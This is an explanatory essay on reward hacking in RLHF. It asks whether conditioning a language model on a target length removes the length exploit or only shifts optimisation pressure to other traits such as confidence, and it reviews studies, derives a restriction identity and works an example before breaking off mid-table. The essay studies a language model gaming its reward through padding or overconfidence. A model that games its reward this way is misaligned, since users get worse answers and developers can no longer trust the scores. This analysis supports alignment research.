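# Does conditioning a policy on an exploited attribute remove reward hacking or relocate it?

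## How training for reward makes a model exploit length

Reward hacking is a failure of machine-learning systems that learn by maximising a score. The score stands in for something the designers want but cannot measure directly, and training raises the score without improving what they want. In language models, the best documented example is length. Scoring systems often rate long answers above short ones of the same quality, and models trained on those scores become long-winded. One proposed remedy is conditioning, in which developers state the desired length in the model's input so that the model no longer chooses it. Whether this ends the exploitation or moves it to another property of the answer depends on how training for reward works.

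### From human preferences to a policy

A language model takes a prompt x and produces a response y one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It assigns a probability to every possible response, and the user sees one sample from that distribution. In reinforcement learning, the distribution is called a policy, written π(y|x). Training changes the policy to make high-reward responses more probable.

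Nobody can write down a formula for the reward for most of what people ask of a chatbot, so reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) learns a reward from people's preferences. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual procedure. Developers first fine-tune a pretrained model on examples of good answers. They then have this model write pairs of answers to the same prompts, ask people which answer they prefer, and train a second network, the reward model, on those choices. The reward model takes a prompt x and a response y and returns a single number, r(x,y). Its training usually assumes the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that a person prefers one answer to another depends only on the difference between their rewards. If one answer's reward is a point higher, the odds that a person prefers it are about 2.7 to 1. Finally,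 a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the fine-tuned model, now called the policy, to earn more of this reward.

The reward model's output is a proxy reward. The true reward is what the developers are after, say an answer that is correct, useful and no longer than it needs to be, and nobody can compute it for an arbitrary response. The proxy is most reliable on the sort of answers that people compared, and less so on anything unlike them. For that reason training maximises the proxy minus a charge for moving away from the starting point:

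$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D,\; y\sim\pi(\cdot|x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot|x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot|x)\big)$$

The first term is the average proxy reward of the policy's responses to prompts from the training set D. The second is the KL penalty, which is based on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the policy's distribution has moved from that of the reference policy π_ref, normally the fine-tuned model that training started from. The divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical, and the coefficient β sets how strongly it is penalized. According to Rafailov and colleagues, the penalty keeps the policy near the responses on which the reward model is accurate and stops it from collapsing onto a few high-scoring answers.

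This objective has an exact solution, which Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, credit in part to work by Peters and Schaal from 2007:

$$\pi^{*}(y|x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)\,\exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

The optimal policy's probability for a response is the reference policy's probability multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with the response's reward, then divided by Z(x) so that the probabilities add up to one. If two responses are equally likely under the reference policy and one scores a point higher, the optimal policy produces the higher-scoring one about 7 times as often as the other when β is 0.5, and about 22,000 times as often when β is 0.1.

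The reward affects the optimal policy only through differences between responses to the same prompt. Adding a bonus that depends only on the prompt doesn't change the optimum, because Z(x) absorbs it, and the argument for conditioning relies on this. Multiplying every reward by a constant does change the policy, just as dividing β by that constant would.

The reward r can come from human preferences or, in mathematics and programming, from an automatic checker. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) points out that the objective has the same form either way. The algorithms that developers run only approximate the optimum. The older standard, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), trains an extra network alongside the policy to predict the reward. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, omits that network. For each prompt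 it samples a group of responses (64 in the original work), scores them all, subtracts the group's average from each score and divides by the group's standard deviation. It then makes responses that scored above the average more probable and the rest less probable. It also adds the KL penalty directly to the training loss. Because of the division, a group whose scores differ only slightly still pushes the policy at full strength towards whatever the higher-scoring responses had in common.

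### What counts as reward hacking

Reward hacking means raising the proxy reward without raising the true reward. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) gives the first formal definition, which is somewhat stricter. It calls a proxy and a true reward hackable if some change of policy raises the proxy reward and lowers the true one. In the paper's example, the owner of a cleaning robot cares equally about three rooms, but the proxy counts only the attic. A robot that cleans only the attic then scores higher on the proxy than one that cleans the bedroom and the kitchen, though the owner would prefer the second result. The paper also proves that, when every randomised policy is allowed, a pair of rewards is unhackable only if the two rank all policies identically or one of them is constant.

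So nearly any proxy is hackable in principle, but training will not necessarily hack it. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) ties the definition more closely to what training does. It requires a proxy to correlate with the true reward across the behaviour of some base policy, and defines hacking as optimising the proxy in a way that leaves the true reward below that policy's level. Many long answers would not meet this definition, because a padded answer may be about as useful as the shorter one it replaced. It still counts as reward hacking in the wider sense, since the score went up and the answer got no better.

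### Why long answers score well

Length is exploitable partly because it is a reasonable clue to quality. *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (2024) compared answers written under instructions to be concise, under no special instructions, and under instructions to be detailed. The detailed answers won most often and the concise ones least often, in line with how much information they carried. But people also find complex answers hard to judge and may take length as a sign of thoroughness, as Wang, Tian and colleagues observe in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026). In *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026), the preferred answers to clinical questions were systematically longer but no safer.

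The preference for longer responses in the raw data can be slight. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) examined preference data in which chosen responses averaged 956 characters and rejected ones 940. *PARIKSHA* (2024), an evaluation of language models on multilingual data, found that AI judges picked the longer of two answers about 60% of the time when the gap was 40 to 100 words. Human raters favoured longer answers slightly more than the AI judges did.

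Optimisation turns a small reward for length into a large shift towards longer answers. Suppose the proxy is the sum of a quality score and a small bonus for every token. The exponential factor in the optimum then splits into a part for quality and a part for length, and the length part grows exponentially with the number of tokens. If 100 extra tokens add 0.2 to the score and β is 0.04, the optimal policy multiplies the odds of the longer of two equally good answers by about 150, relative to the reference policy. Training makes longer answers more probable because they score slightly higher, whether or not the model represents length as a goal.

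### Length in RLHF, measured

The standard evidence that this happens comes from *A Long Way to Go* (2023). Singhal, Xu and colleagues applied RLHF with PPO to Llama-7B, a small open model from Meta, using three public preference datasets: WebGPT (long answers to general questions), Stack (technical questions) and RLCD (conversation). They measured length at each stage.

| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
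|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the preferences | human labels | upvotes | generated automatically |
| Accuracy of always picking the longer answer | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Correlation of length with reward-model score | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Mean length before and after PPO, in tokens | 100 → 230 | 203 → 257 | 59 → 94 |
| Share of the reward gain not due to length | 2% | 53% | 27% |

The second and third rows show that the reward model favors length more strongly than its training data does. On WebGPT the longer answer wins only 55.7% of comparisons, yet among several answers to the same prompt the reward model's score correlates with length at 0.72. Singhal and colleagues traced this to the way reward models learn. They tracked each training pair over several passes through the data and found that the reward model kept scoring the two answers nearly equally on most pairs. It became confident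 mostly on pairs where the longer answer had won. Where it was confidently wrong, it had usually scored the longer answer higher.

The last row comes from sorting responses into bins 20 tokens wide and comparing rewards before and after PPO within each bin. Any gain inside a bin must come from something other than length. On WebGPT the reward rose by 0.82 in total but by only 0.02 within bins, so about 98% of the gain came from the shift towards longer answers. That share was about 47% on Stack and 73% on RLCD. The WebGPT figure is less reliable because responses before and after training barely overlapped in length, so few bins contained both. With a KL coefficient three times as high, which kept the lengths closer together, length still accounted for most of the gain on WebGPT (85%) and RLCD (81%), but not on Stack (43%). Stack may be the exception because its answers started out near the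 maximum length and had little room to grow.

A further experiment replaced the learned reward model with a reward only for coming close to a fixed length, longer than the policy's usual one. Simulated judges built from OpenAI models compared the resulting answers with those of the starting model, before PPO. The length-only policy won 56% of comparisons on WebGPT, 59% on Stack and 64% on RLCD, while policies trained on the real reward models won 58%, 58% and 63%. Singhal and colleagues acknowledge that such judges may favour long answers, but that bias cannot fully explain the results, because picking the longest of eight samples from the starting model gave longer answers on WebGPT than length-only training did (141 tokens against 118) and won only 48% of the time. On WebGPT and RLCD, removing the KL penalty also made the answers longer and lowered the win rate. Singhal and colleagues suspect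 that the penalty rules out repetitive padding, so the policy has to reach the required length with more descriptive text. If so, some of the text that training for length adds is real content.

They also tried to stop answers from growing longer. Four of their interventions changed the PPO stage: a higher KL coefficient, a penalty on length, a rule that left overlong responses out of the updates, and a rescaling of the rewards. Where training succeeded, these usually shortened the answers. On WebGPT, the mean length fell from 230 tokens to between 120 and 128, still above the supervised model's 100. On the other two datasets, answers also stayed longer than before reinforcement learning under every change to PPO. Every change also produced a lower reward than standard PPO. The length penalty produced a usable policy only on RLCD, and leaving out long responses worked only on WebGPT; elsewhere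 the reward failed to rise during training. These results are roughly what one would expect if length was the easiest way to raise the score.

Changing the preference data did better in one case, but removing a bias from the data does not reliably remove it from the reward model. Singhal and colleagues discarded pairs until the longer answer was preferred half the time at every size of length gap. On Stack, the resulting policy wrote shorter answers than the model it started from, 148 tokens against 203, and the simulated judges preferred them to those of standard PPO 57% of the time. On WebGPT, the same method produced a reward model barely more accurate than chance. On RLCD, the correlation between length and reward fell only from 0.67 to 0.62, even though the data no longer favoured longer answers.

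Reward models since 2023 have not all favoured long answers. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) gave five of them concise and wordy versions of correct answers to school mathematics problems, and found a bias related to length in every one. An older model favoured wordy answers. Several recent ones, whose developers had curated the training data against verbosity, marked them down, sometimes so heavily that a concise wrong answer scored above a wordy correct one. Policies trained with such models can still learn to give longer answers. In *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, Li, Lou and colleagues (2026) report that plain GRPO, with one of the same five models supplying the reward, doubled the average answer of Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, from 1,171 to 2,343 tokens on a benchmark of chat prompts.

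Singhal and colleagues tested remedies that changed the reward, the training procedure or the data, but none specified a length in the policy's input. Even the length-only reward had a target that the policy was never given. Conditioning puts the target in the prompt and trains the policy to meet it. If the prompt specifies the length, does exploiting length still increase the model's reward? If not, what happens to the pressure that used to make its answers longer?

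## What conditioning is, and how it differs from penalties and debiased rewards

A conditioned policy takes as input a target value a for some attribute of the response, such as a length of 100 tokens or a low level of toxicity, as well as the usual prompt x. The policy, written π(y|x,a), gives a separate distribution over responses y for each combination of prompt and target.

The extra input does nothing by itself, because a model can learn to ignore it. Conditioning also needs a rule that ties the response to the target. Let f(y) be the measured value of the attribute, here the number of tokens in the response. One such rule charges the policy for every token by which it misses the target:

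$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\,a,\; y\sim\pi(\cdot|x,a)}\big[r(x,y) - \lambda\,|f(y)-a|\,\big] \;-\; \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot|x,a)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot|x,a)\big)$$

The proxy reward and the KL penalty are the same as in ordinary RLHF, except that the target is now part of the input. The coefficient λ sets the binding, which is how strictly training makes the response match the target. A very large λ effectively limits the policy to responses of the right length. If λ is zero, the reward does not depend on the target.

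Suppose the prompt "Why is the sky blue?" has two equally good answers, one of 100 tokens and one padded to 300. The reward model gives both 1.0 for quality and adds 0.002 per token, so the short answer scores 1.2 and the long one 1.6. Unconditioned training therefore favours the long one. Now suppose conditioning sets a target of 100 tokens and deducts 0.005 for each token over it. The long answer is 200 tokens over, so it loses 1.0 and drops to 0.6, while the short one stays at 1.2. If the deduction were only 0.001 per token, the long answer would score 1.4 and still win. The deduction per token has to exceed what the reward model adds per token (0.002 here), or the policy gains by overshooting. With a large enough deduction, long answers can still score higher under conditioning, but only when the target calls for them.

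### Four kinds of conditioning

Researchers use "conditioning" for several procedures, which differ in who chooses the attribute's value and whether anything enforces it. A result about one procedure may not apply to the others.

| Kind | Who sets the value in training | Who sets it in use | What enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commanded target | The training program, which draws a target for each prompt | The user or developer | A reward for matching it |
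| Attached label | An annotator or a predictor, which measures it on an existing response | The user or developer | Nothing, in the basic method |
| Reward score or objective weights | A reward model measures the score; the training program draws the weights | The user or developer | For scores, usually nothing; for weights, a reward that uses the same weights |
| Permission to exploit | The developers, who write it into the training prompt | Usually nobody, because the developers leave it out | Nothing; the reward stays the same |

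The objective above describes a commanded target. Examples include L1, a reasoning model that learned to meet a stated token count, and policies whose reward model takes a length instruction into account when scoring an answer.

Scores and weights look alike as inputs but work differently. When the input is a score, the padded answer is labeled with its score of 1.6 during training, and the model learns what answers with that score look like. A user who later asks for a high score is asking for whatever high-scoring answers have in common, including length. MIRO, an image generator, takes reward scores as inputs in this way. When the input is a set of weights, the policy learns to serve a range of trade-offs. *Conditioned Language Policy* (2024) fine-tunes a single model that can balance conflicting objectives differently each time someone uses it. Suppose the objectives are the reward model's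 score and brevity, and the user's weights amount to a penalty of 0.003 per token. The short answer about the sky then gets a total of 0.9 and the padded one 0.7. This is a length penalty whose size the user chooses, and the policy still decides how long the answer should be.

Permission differs from the others because its input is an instruction, not a value of the attribute. In inoculation prompting, developers add to the training prompt a sentence that allows or even requests the exploit. The padded answer still earns 1.6 against 1.2, so training favours it as strongly as before. The developers hope that the model will associate padding with the sentence and pad less once the sentence is removed.

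### Labels attached to existing data

Attached labels have the longest record in language models. Dong, Wang and colleagues at NVIDIA proposed them in *SteerLM* (2023) as a simpler alternative to RLHF. They first used Open Assistant, a public set of conversations with human ratings, to train a model to predict seven attributes of an answer, including quality, helpfulness, humour and toxicity, on a scale from 0 to 9. They used this predictor to label Open Assistant and a larger dataset, then fine-tuned a language model to reproduce each answer given the prompt and a string of labels such as "quality:6,toxicity:0,humor:9". Finally, they sampled new answers at the highest quality setting, labelled them with the predictor, and fine-tuned the model again on the result. Anyone using the model can write the label string by hand.

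No step in this procedure rewards the model for matching a label. Fine-tuning only raises the probability of each answer given its label. The last step shows most clearly how a label differs from a commanded target. If the model is given a quality label of 9 and produces an answer that the predictor rates 5, that answer goes back into the training data labeled 5, without a penalty. If the dataset also had verbosity labels, a padded answer about the sky would get a high one, and the model would learn to write such answers when the label is high.

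The labels did have some effect. On 100 prompts that people had written to provoke bad behaviour, the average automatic toxicity score rose across the four label settings tested, from 0.063 with the toxicity label at 0 to 0.104 with it at 9. That is a small change for moving the label from its minimum to its maximum. Humour was tested on two prompts. When asked for a joke, the model told one with the humour label at 9, but with the label at 6 or below it said it didn't know any.

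SteerLM had no label for length. Dong and colleagues evaluated their 43-billion-parameter model with quality and helpfulness set to 9 and all other attributes set to 0, and its answers averaged 1,906 characters, compared with 1,193 for ChatGPT-3.5. Human raters preferred its answers, though by a slightly smaller margin than a GPT-4 judge did, so the extra text was probably not all padding. But if human raters tend to rate long answers higher for quality, a request for top quality is partly a request for length. The comparison doesn't show how much, because the two models also differ in training data and in many other ways.

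Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2*, worked with data that does include a verbosity rating. They acknowledge that the original method does not explicitly enforce the attributes, and their revision, SteerLM 2.0, starts from the distribution that a properly conditioned model ought to have:

$$P(y|a,x) \;\propto\; P(a|x,y)\,P(y|x)$$

P(y|x) is an ordinary fine-tuned model, and P(a|x,y) is the attribute predictor's probability that the response has the requested attributes. Multiplying them shifts probability towards responses that fit the request. The result has the same form as the optimum of KL-penalised training, with P(y|x) as the reference policy, log P(a|x,y) as the reward and β equal to 1. SteerLM 2.0 therefore enforces its labels, but only as the predictor measures them. In practice, Wang, Dong and colleagues sampled ten responses to each of 20,000 prompts, weighted them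 by how well they fitted this distribution, and trained the model towards the weighted set.

They did all of this at one setting, with verbosity and complexity at 2 out of 4 and the three quality attributes at 4. Two rounds raised the score on MT-Bench, a test of multi-turn conversation, from 8.17 to 8.28 and barely changed the average length (from 1,444 to 1,472 characters). The answers may have improved, but an experiment at a single setting can't show that the model follows the verbosity label any better.

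Researchers still use labelling. *Steerable by Design* (2026) trains a model, Mancelle-3B, on signals that the training program extracts from each reply. When the model is used, the signals come from examples or a description of the concept the user wants. For comparison, the paper also fine-tunes an older model on 361,018 conversations with SteerLM-style lists of attributes and levels. Both methods depend on a label meaning the same thing when a person requests it as when a program measured it, and fine-tuning alone doesn't guarantee that.

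### Remedies that change the reward

A length penalty changes the policy's reward from r(x,y) to r(x,y) − αL(y), where L(y) is the number of tokens, and leaves its input unchanged. In the example about the sky, α = 0.002 exactly cancels the bonus, so both answers earn 1.0. At α = 0.001 the padded answer still earns more, 1.3 to 1.1. At α = 0.003 it earns less, 0.7 to 0.9, but so would a 300-token answer whose extra explanation was worth another 0.1. The penalty per token is the same for every prompt, regardless of how long an answer the prompt needs, and the length the policy learns to produce depends on how that penalty compares with the rest of the reward. A commanded target can vary by prompt, but somebody has to know what it should be.

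A single value of α may not fit every length. Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, trained a small network to predict a reward model's score from length alone. The score rose almost in a straight line for short responses, levelled off for longer ones, and in some cases dipped slightly at the end. If the bonus in the example stopped growing at 200 tokens, the penalty that was exactly right before would put the padded answer 0.2 below an equally good short one. Zhao and colleagues therefore used the fitted curve to retrain the reward model, so that its scores no longer correlated with the network's predictions.

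A debiased reward of this sort removes the bonus before the policy ever sees it. The earlier standard example is the two-headed reward model of Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *ODIN*. Its last layer produces two numbers, a quality reward and a length reward, and three pressures shape them during training:

- The sum of the two has to predict which answer people preferred, as in any Bradley–Terry reward model.
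- A second loss pushes the correlation between the quality reward and the token count towards zero, and the correlation between the length reward and the token count towards one.
- A third keeps the weights behind the two outputs at right angles, so that they draw on different features of the text.

The length reward thus captures whatever preference for long answers the data contains, and reinforcement learning then uses the quality reward alone. If the separation worked perfectly, both answers about the sky would have a quality reward of 1.0, while the length reward would be 0.2 for the short answer and 0.6 for the padded one. The policy would then gain nothing by padding, though it could still gain from anything else that the quality reward overvalues.

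On Open Assistant data, the rank correlation between reward and length was 0.42 with a standard reward model and 0.01 with the quality reward, while accuracy fell only from 70.1% to 69.2%. Chen and colleagues then trained a 7-billion-parameter model with each reward and compared policies of similar average length, to keep a judge's bias toward long answers from affecting the result. From 210 tokens upwards, GPT-4 rated the policies trained on the quality reward higher, even when the standard rewards were combined with length penalties, clipping and more tuning. Eight students who rated a sample of the answers also favored the quality-reward policies.

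The separation was less complete than the correlation suggests. The debiased model agreed with people 82.4% of the time when they had preferred the longer of two answers, but only 45.4% of the time when they had preferred the shorter one. That is better than the standard model's 39.3% but still worse than chance. One possible reason is that the loss measures correlation across a batch that mixes many prompts, while the optimal policy depends only on differences between answers to the same prompt. A preference for length can remain in those differences.

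*HelpSteer2* uses a similar remedy, with human verbosity ratings instead of token counts. Its reward model predicts five attributes separately, but Wang, Dong and colleagues used only helpfulness, correctness and coherence in the reward for PPO, leaving out verbosity and complexity. Answers averaged 1,497 characters after PPO, compared with 1,514 before. Accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, fell from 60% to 56%, which the researchers suspect happened because the PPO training data included too few multiple-choice questions. They didn't run PPO with verbosity included, so the drop isn't evidence that optimization pressure moved from length to something else.

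Developers can also limit the average length over all prompts. Mathematically, this is a length penalty in which α adjusts until the average meets the limit. The policy can still write long answers to the prompts where length increases the reward most. If its other answers are short enough to keep the average under the limit, α is zero, and the padded answer about the sky keeps its entire lead of 0.4.

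All these remedies, including conditioning on a length or a label, require developers to name the attribute first, but some reward hacking has no nameable attribute. *Sail into the Headwind* (Rashidinejad and Tian, 2024) analyses learning from a fixed set of preferences that includes few examples of some answers. In a constructed case with three possible answers, a bad answer appears so rarely that it can be marked as preferred by chance. Several standard methods have at least about a one in ten chance of ending up well short of the best policy in this case. The failure involves no attribute, such as length or format, that developers could condition on or subtract from the reward.

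### Correcting the evaluation

Length-controlled evaluation leaves the policy and its reward unchanged. AlpacaEval is a public benchmark in which a GPT-4 judge compares a model's answers to 805 instructions with those of a baseline model. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois et al., 2024) fits a regression that explains the judge's choices by which model wrote the answer, how much longer it was than the baseline's, and how hard the instruction was. It then sets the length term to zero and recomputes the win rate, which estimates how often the model would have won with answers as long as the baseline's. The paper also describes this as conditioning, but it conditions the regression, and the language model receives no target.

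The correction made it much harder to game the benchmark with wordy answers. Before it, telling the baseline model to be concise or detailed moved its win rate between 22.9% and 64.3%. Afterward, the range was 41.9% to 51.6%. The benchmark's correlation with the rankings of Chatbot Arena, where people vote on anonymous answers, rose from 0.94 to 0.98.

The length correction could also be exploited through length itself, by making answers shorter instead of longer. Dubois and colleagues cut GPT-4's answers down to a few characters, except those that were much better than the baseline's and about as long. The correction raised this set's win rate from 3.7% to 25.9%, because the regression attributed the losses to shortness. Constraining the length term lowered the figure to 12.2%.

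None of this changes the training reward. A policy trained on the biased reward model still receives 1.6 for the padded answer about the sky and 1.2 for the short one, and only its leaderboard rank drops. Dubois and colleagues suggest that the same regression could correct the reward in RLHF, which would then be another debiased reward.

### Verbosity and effort settings in commercial models

Several companies now sell models with a built-in control of this kind. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5 for developers* (2025) describes a verbosity setting with the values low, medium and high. In its demonstration, the answer to why the sky is blue grows from just under 90 words at low to about 260 at high, and changes from a single paragraph to a series of bulleted lists. Explicit instructions override the setting, so a request for five paragraphs should produce five at any level, though the paragraphs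 may be longer or shorter. An OpenAI help page adds that verbosity influences the level of detail but sets no hard limit.

Effort settings mostly control how much a model reasons before it answers. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 models have levels from low to max. Google's Gemini 3 has a thinking level, which *New Gemini API updates for Gemini 3* (Basu Mallick and Schmid, 2025) says controls the maximum depth of thinking. *Effort*, Anthropic's developer guide for Claude, calls Claude's effort setting "a behavioral signal, not a strict token budget". At low effort, Claude still thinks about problems that are hard enough, but less than it would at a higher level. A separate parameter puts a hard limit on total output.

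Changing the effort level also barely affects the length of Claude Fable 5.2's answers, so Anthropic advises developers to ask for the length they want in the prompt. Anthropic's *Choosing a Claude model and effort level in Claude Code* lists the behaviours that the level does change, including how many files the model reads, how much it checks its work and how far it goes before it consults the user. Effort therefore controls a loosely defined attribute, and the binding is weak.

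The companies' documents explain what these settings do and recommend values for different tasks, but they don't explain how the models learned to respond to them. The models could have learned this from a reward for matching the setting, which would make the setting a commanded target, or from fine-tuning on labelled examples. The documents also don't report whether training with the setting shifted any attribute it was not supposed to control.

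## The argument that conditioning removes the incentive

A commanded target takes the choice of length away from the policy. The argument that this removes the incentive to exploit length has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Somebody other than the policy sets the target a, and nothing the policy writes can change it.
2. The response has to match the target, so f(y) = a.
3. The proxy reward has two parts, r(x,y) = q(x,y) + g(x,f(y)). The length bonus g depends only on the prompt and the length, and q covers everything else about the response.
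4. Therefore every response that meets the target earns the same bonus, g(x,a), and the policy cannot raise it.

In the earlier example about the sky, suppose the reward model adds 0.002 per token. Every permitted answer then gets a bonus of 0.2 if the target is 100 tokens, or 0.6 if the user asks for 300. In both cases the bonus is the same for every permitted answer, so the policy can increase its reward only by raising q. That would be harmless if q measured quality accurately, but the premises don't guarantee that it does.

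Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021) give a formal way to state the first premise in *Agent Incentives*. They draw a decision problem as a diagram in which arrows run from causes to effects, with separate nodes for the agent's decision and its utility. An agent has an instrumental control incentive over a variable if it can influence its utility through that variable. In one example, a system recommends posts to earn clicks. Posts affect the user's opinions and opinions affect clicks, so the system may gain clicks by changing opinions, which its designers do not want. A related paper, *Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact* (2020), covers the case where no path of arrows leads from the decision to a variable, so the decision cannot influence it.

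The policy has no incentive to control a target length that the user types before the model answers, because the response has no causal effect on it. The policy still has an incentive to control the response's actual length, which it produces and which affects the reward. Supplying a target therefore doesn't change the length incentive unless the response also has to match it.

If the premises hold, conditioning has an advantage over penalties and debiased rewards because developers don't need to know how large the length bonus is. A penalty has to match the bonus at every length, which is awkward when the bonus follows a curve like the one Zhao and colleagues fitted. Under conditioning, g can level off, dip or differ between prompts and still add the same amount to every permitted response.

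*Unlocking the Critic* (2026) shows how sensitive the alternative, debiasing the reward, can be to the strength of the correction. It trained policies on the scores of a frozen critic, a network that rates responses, after correcting those scores for length at four strengths, including zero. Without the correction, the scores favoured short responses and the policy's responses shrank by 35.2%. As the correction grew stronger, the change in length went to −4.2%, then +12.8%, and finally +33.6% at full strength. The paper attributes both the shortening and the lengthening to the policy exploiting whatever dependence on length the reward still had. None of these policies received a target length, so the experiment tested debiasing and not conditioning, but it shows what can go wrong when the policy controls length and developers have to get the correction exactly right.

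### The restriction identity

The argument so far covers only the length bonus. Comparing the best conditioned policy with the best unconditioned one shows what happens to everything else.

Fix a prompt x and a target a, and let Y_a be the set of responses of length a. The comparison needs three assumptions:

- Binding is exact, so the conditioned policy produces only responses in Y_a.
- The reward ignores the target, so a given response earns the same score whatever length the user asked for.
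- Both policies train with the same β and the same reference policy.

The conditioned policy then faces the usual KL-penalised problem on a smaller set of responses:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \sum_{y\in Y_a} \pi(y)\left[\,r(x,y) - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)}\right] \quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_{y\in Y_a}\pi(y)=1$$

The standard solution uses a Lagrange multiplier, a device for maximising something under a constraint (here, that the probabilities add up to one). *Frustratingly Simple Black-Box Adaptation of Language Models via Logit Bias* (2026) writes out the proof for the set of all possible responses, and the same steps work for Y_a as long as the reference policy can produce responses of that length. Setting the derivative with respect to each π(y) to zero shows that the bracketed quantity must be the same for every response in Y_a. Solving for π(y) gives

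$$\pi^{*}(y|x,a) = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)\,\exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)}{Z_a(x)} \quad\text{for } y\in Y_a$$

and zero for every other response. Because the objective is strictly concave, this is the only solution. Its numerator is the same as the unconditioned optimum's. Only the denominator differs, since Z_a(x) adds up the numerators over Y_a instead of over all responses. Dividing top and bottom by the original Z(x) gives the restriction identity:

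$$\pi^{*}(y|x,a) = \frac{\pi^{*}(y|x)}{\sum_{y'\in Y_a}\pi^{*}(y'|x)} = \pi^{*}\big(y\,|\,x,\; f(y)=a\big)$$

We can construct the optimal conditioned policy from the policy that training without a target would have produced, with all its exploits, by discarding every response of the wrong length and rescaling the remaining probabilities to add up to one.

The length bonus cancels out of this policy because the factor exp(g(x,a)/β) appears in the numerator and in every term of Z_a(x). Once the target is part of the prompt, g(x,a) depends only on the prompt, and Rafailov and colleagues state as a lemma that such a bonus leaves the optimum unchanged.

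Conditioning on length cancels only the length bonus in the reward. Suppose two 100-token answers about the sky are equally good and equally likely under the reference policy, but one sounds more certain and the reward model gives it an extra 0.2 for that. With β at 0.1, the unconditioned policy produces the confident answer about 7.4 times as often as the other. A policy conditioned on a length of 100 tokens produces them in the same ratio, and would do so even if the length bonus were ten times as large.

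The Bayesian view in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) makes the reason more intuitive. It treats the reference policy as a prior belief about what to write, the reward as evidence, and the trained policy as the updated belief. A length requirement is then one more piece of evidence, and the order in which evidence arrives doesn't affect the updated belief. Training on the reward and then selecting answers of length a therefore gives the same result as selecting answers of length a and then training on the reward.

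So conditioning lets a user or developer choose the length and leaves the other exploits at that length unchanged, without adding new ones. But a target can call for answers that the unconditioned policy rarely wrote, and then the user normally sees exploits that used to be rare.

How closely a real model follows the identity depends on how well the assumptions hold. The identity describes the exact optimum, which PPO and GRPO only approximate. The reference policy may also change its behaviour when a target appears in the prompt. If it writes more bluntly when asked for 100 tokens than in the 100-token answers it gives without a length target, the conditioned policy starts from a different distribution and the two sides of the identity no longer match. The same happens if the reward model takes the length instruction into account when scoring the answer.

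### A worked example with length and confidence

A small model illustrates the identity. It adapts a construction that Lamparth and colleagues use to analyse remedies that edit the reward. Each response has two attributes, its length L and its expressed confidence C. Under the reference policy, L and C follow a joint normal distribution with a correlation of −0.5, and each is standardised to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Longer answers are therefore less confident on average, as one would expect if hedges and qualifications take up words.

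The proxy reward is 2L + C, and β is 1. In this example neither attribute makes an answer any better, so both weights are errors in the reward. With a normal reference policy and a linear reward, the optimal policy is also normal. It keeps the same covariance matrix Σ, and its mean is Σw/β, where w holds the reward weights:

$$\frac{\Sigma w}{\beta} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -0.5\\ -0.5 & 1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}2\\1\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}1.5\\0\end{pmatrix}$$

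Unconditioned training therefore makes the average answer 1.5 standard deviations longer and leaves average confidence at 0. Confidence doesn't change on average because the reward for confidence raises it by 1, and the push towards long, hedged answers happens to lower it by the same amount (2 × 0.5). Someone comparing the averages before and after training would wrongly conclude that the policy exploits length but not confidence.

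Now fix the length at a. Under the reference policy, answers of that length have a mean confidence of −0.5a and a variance of 0.75. The reward raises the mean by its weight on confidence times that variance, divided by β, which is 0.75. So

$$\mathbb{E}[C \mid L=a] = 0.75 - 0.5a$$

The reward's weight on length does not appear in this formula, so the conditioned policy would be the same whether the weight were 2, 20 or −5. Restricting the unconditioned policy to length a gives the same result, since 0 − 0.5(a − 1.5) = 0.75 − 0.5a.

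With the target at 0, the reference policy's average length, the length exploit is gone and mean confidence is 0.75. The unconditioned policy's mean confidence was 0 overall, but it was also 0.75 for answers of length 0. Only about 7% of its answers were that short or shorter, so they barely affected the average. At a target of −2, mean confidence is 1.75. The reference policy's confidence at that length accounts for 1 of that, and the exploit adds the same 0.75 as at every other length. The unconditioned policy would produce an answer that short about once in 4,000 tries, so ordinary testing would be unlikely to reveal how confident such answers are.

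The example also shows why the assumption of equal β matters. GRPO's division by the standard deviation changes the effective β, as Lamparth and colleagues point out for a similar rescaling in PPO. Under the reference policy, the standard deviation of the reward is about 1.73 when length varies and about 0.87 when it is fixed. Dividing by the smaller number makes the remaining reward differences twice as large, so GRPO would push a conditioned policy towards confidence twice as hard as an unconditioned one. Holding the total KL budget fixed instead of β also changes the comparison.

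### When the response can miss the target

Exact binding is an idealisation, since most training methods only charge the policy for missing the target. In the example, let the charge be (c/2)(L − a)², where c sets the strength of the binding. Without the charge, the policy's lengths form a bell curve centred on 1.5. The charge multiplies this by a second bell curve centred on the target, and the product is centred on a weighted average of the two:

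$$\mathbb{E}[L] = \frac{1.5 + ca}{1+c}$$

With a target of 0, this gives the following results:

| Binding | Mean length | Mean confidence | Length exploit remaining |
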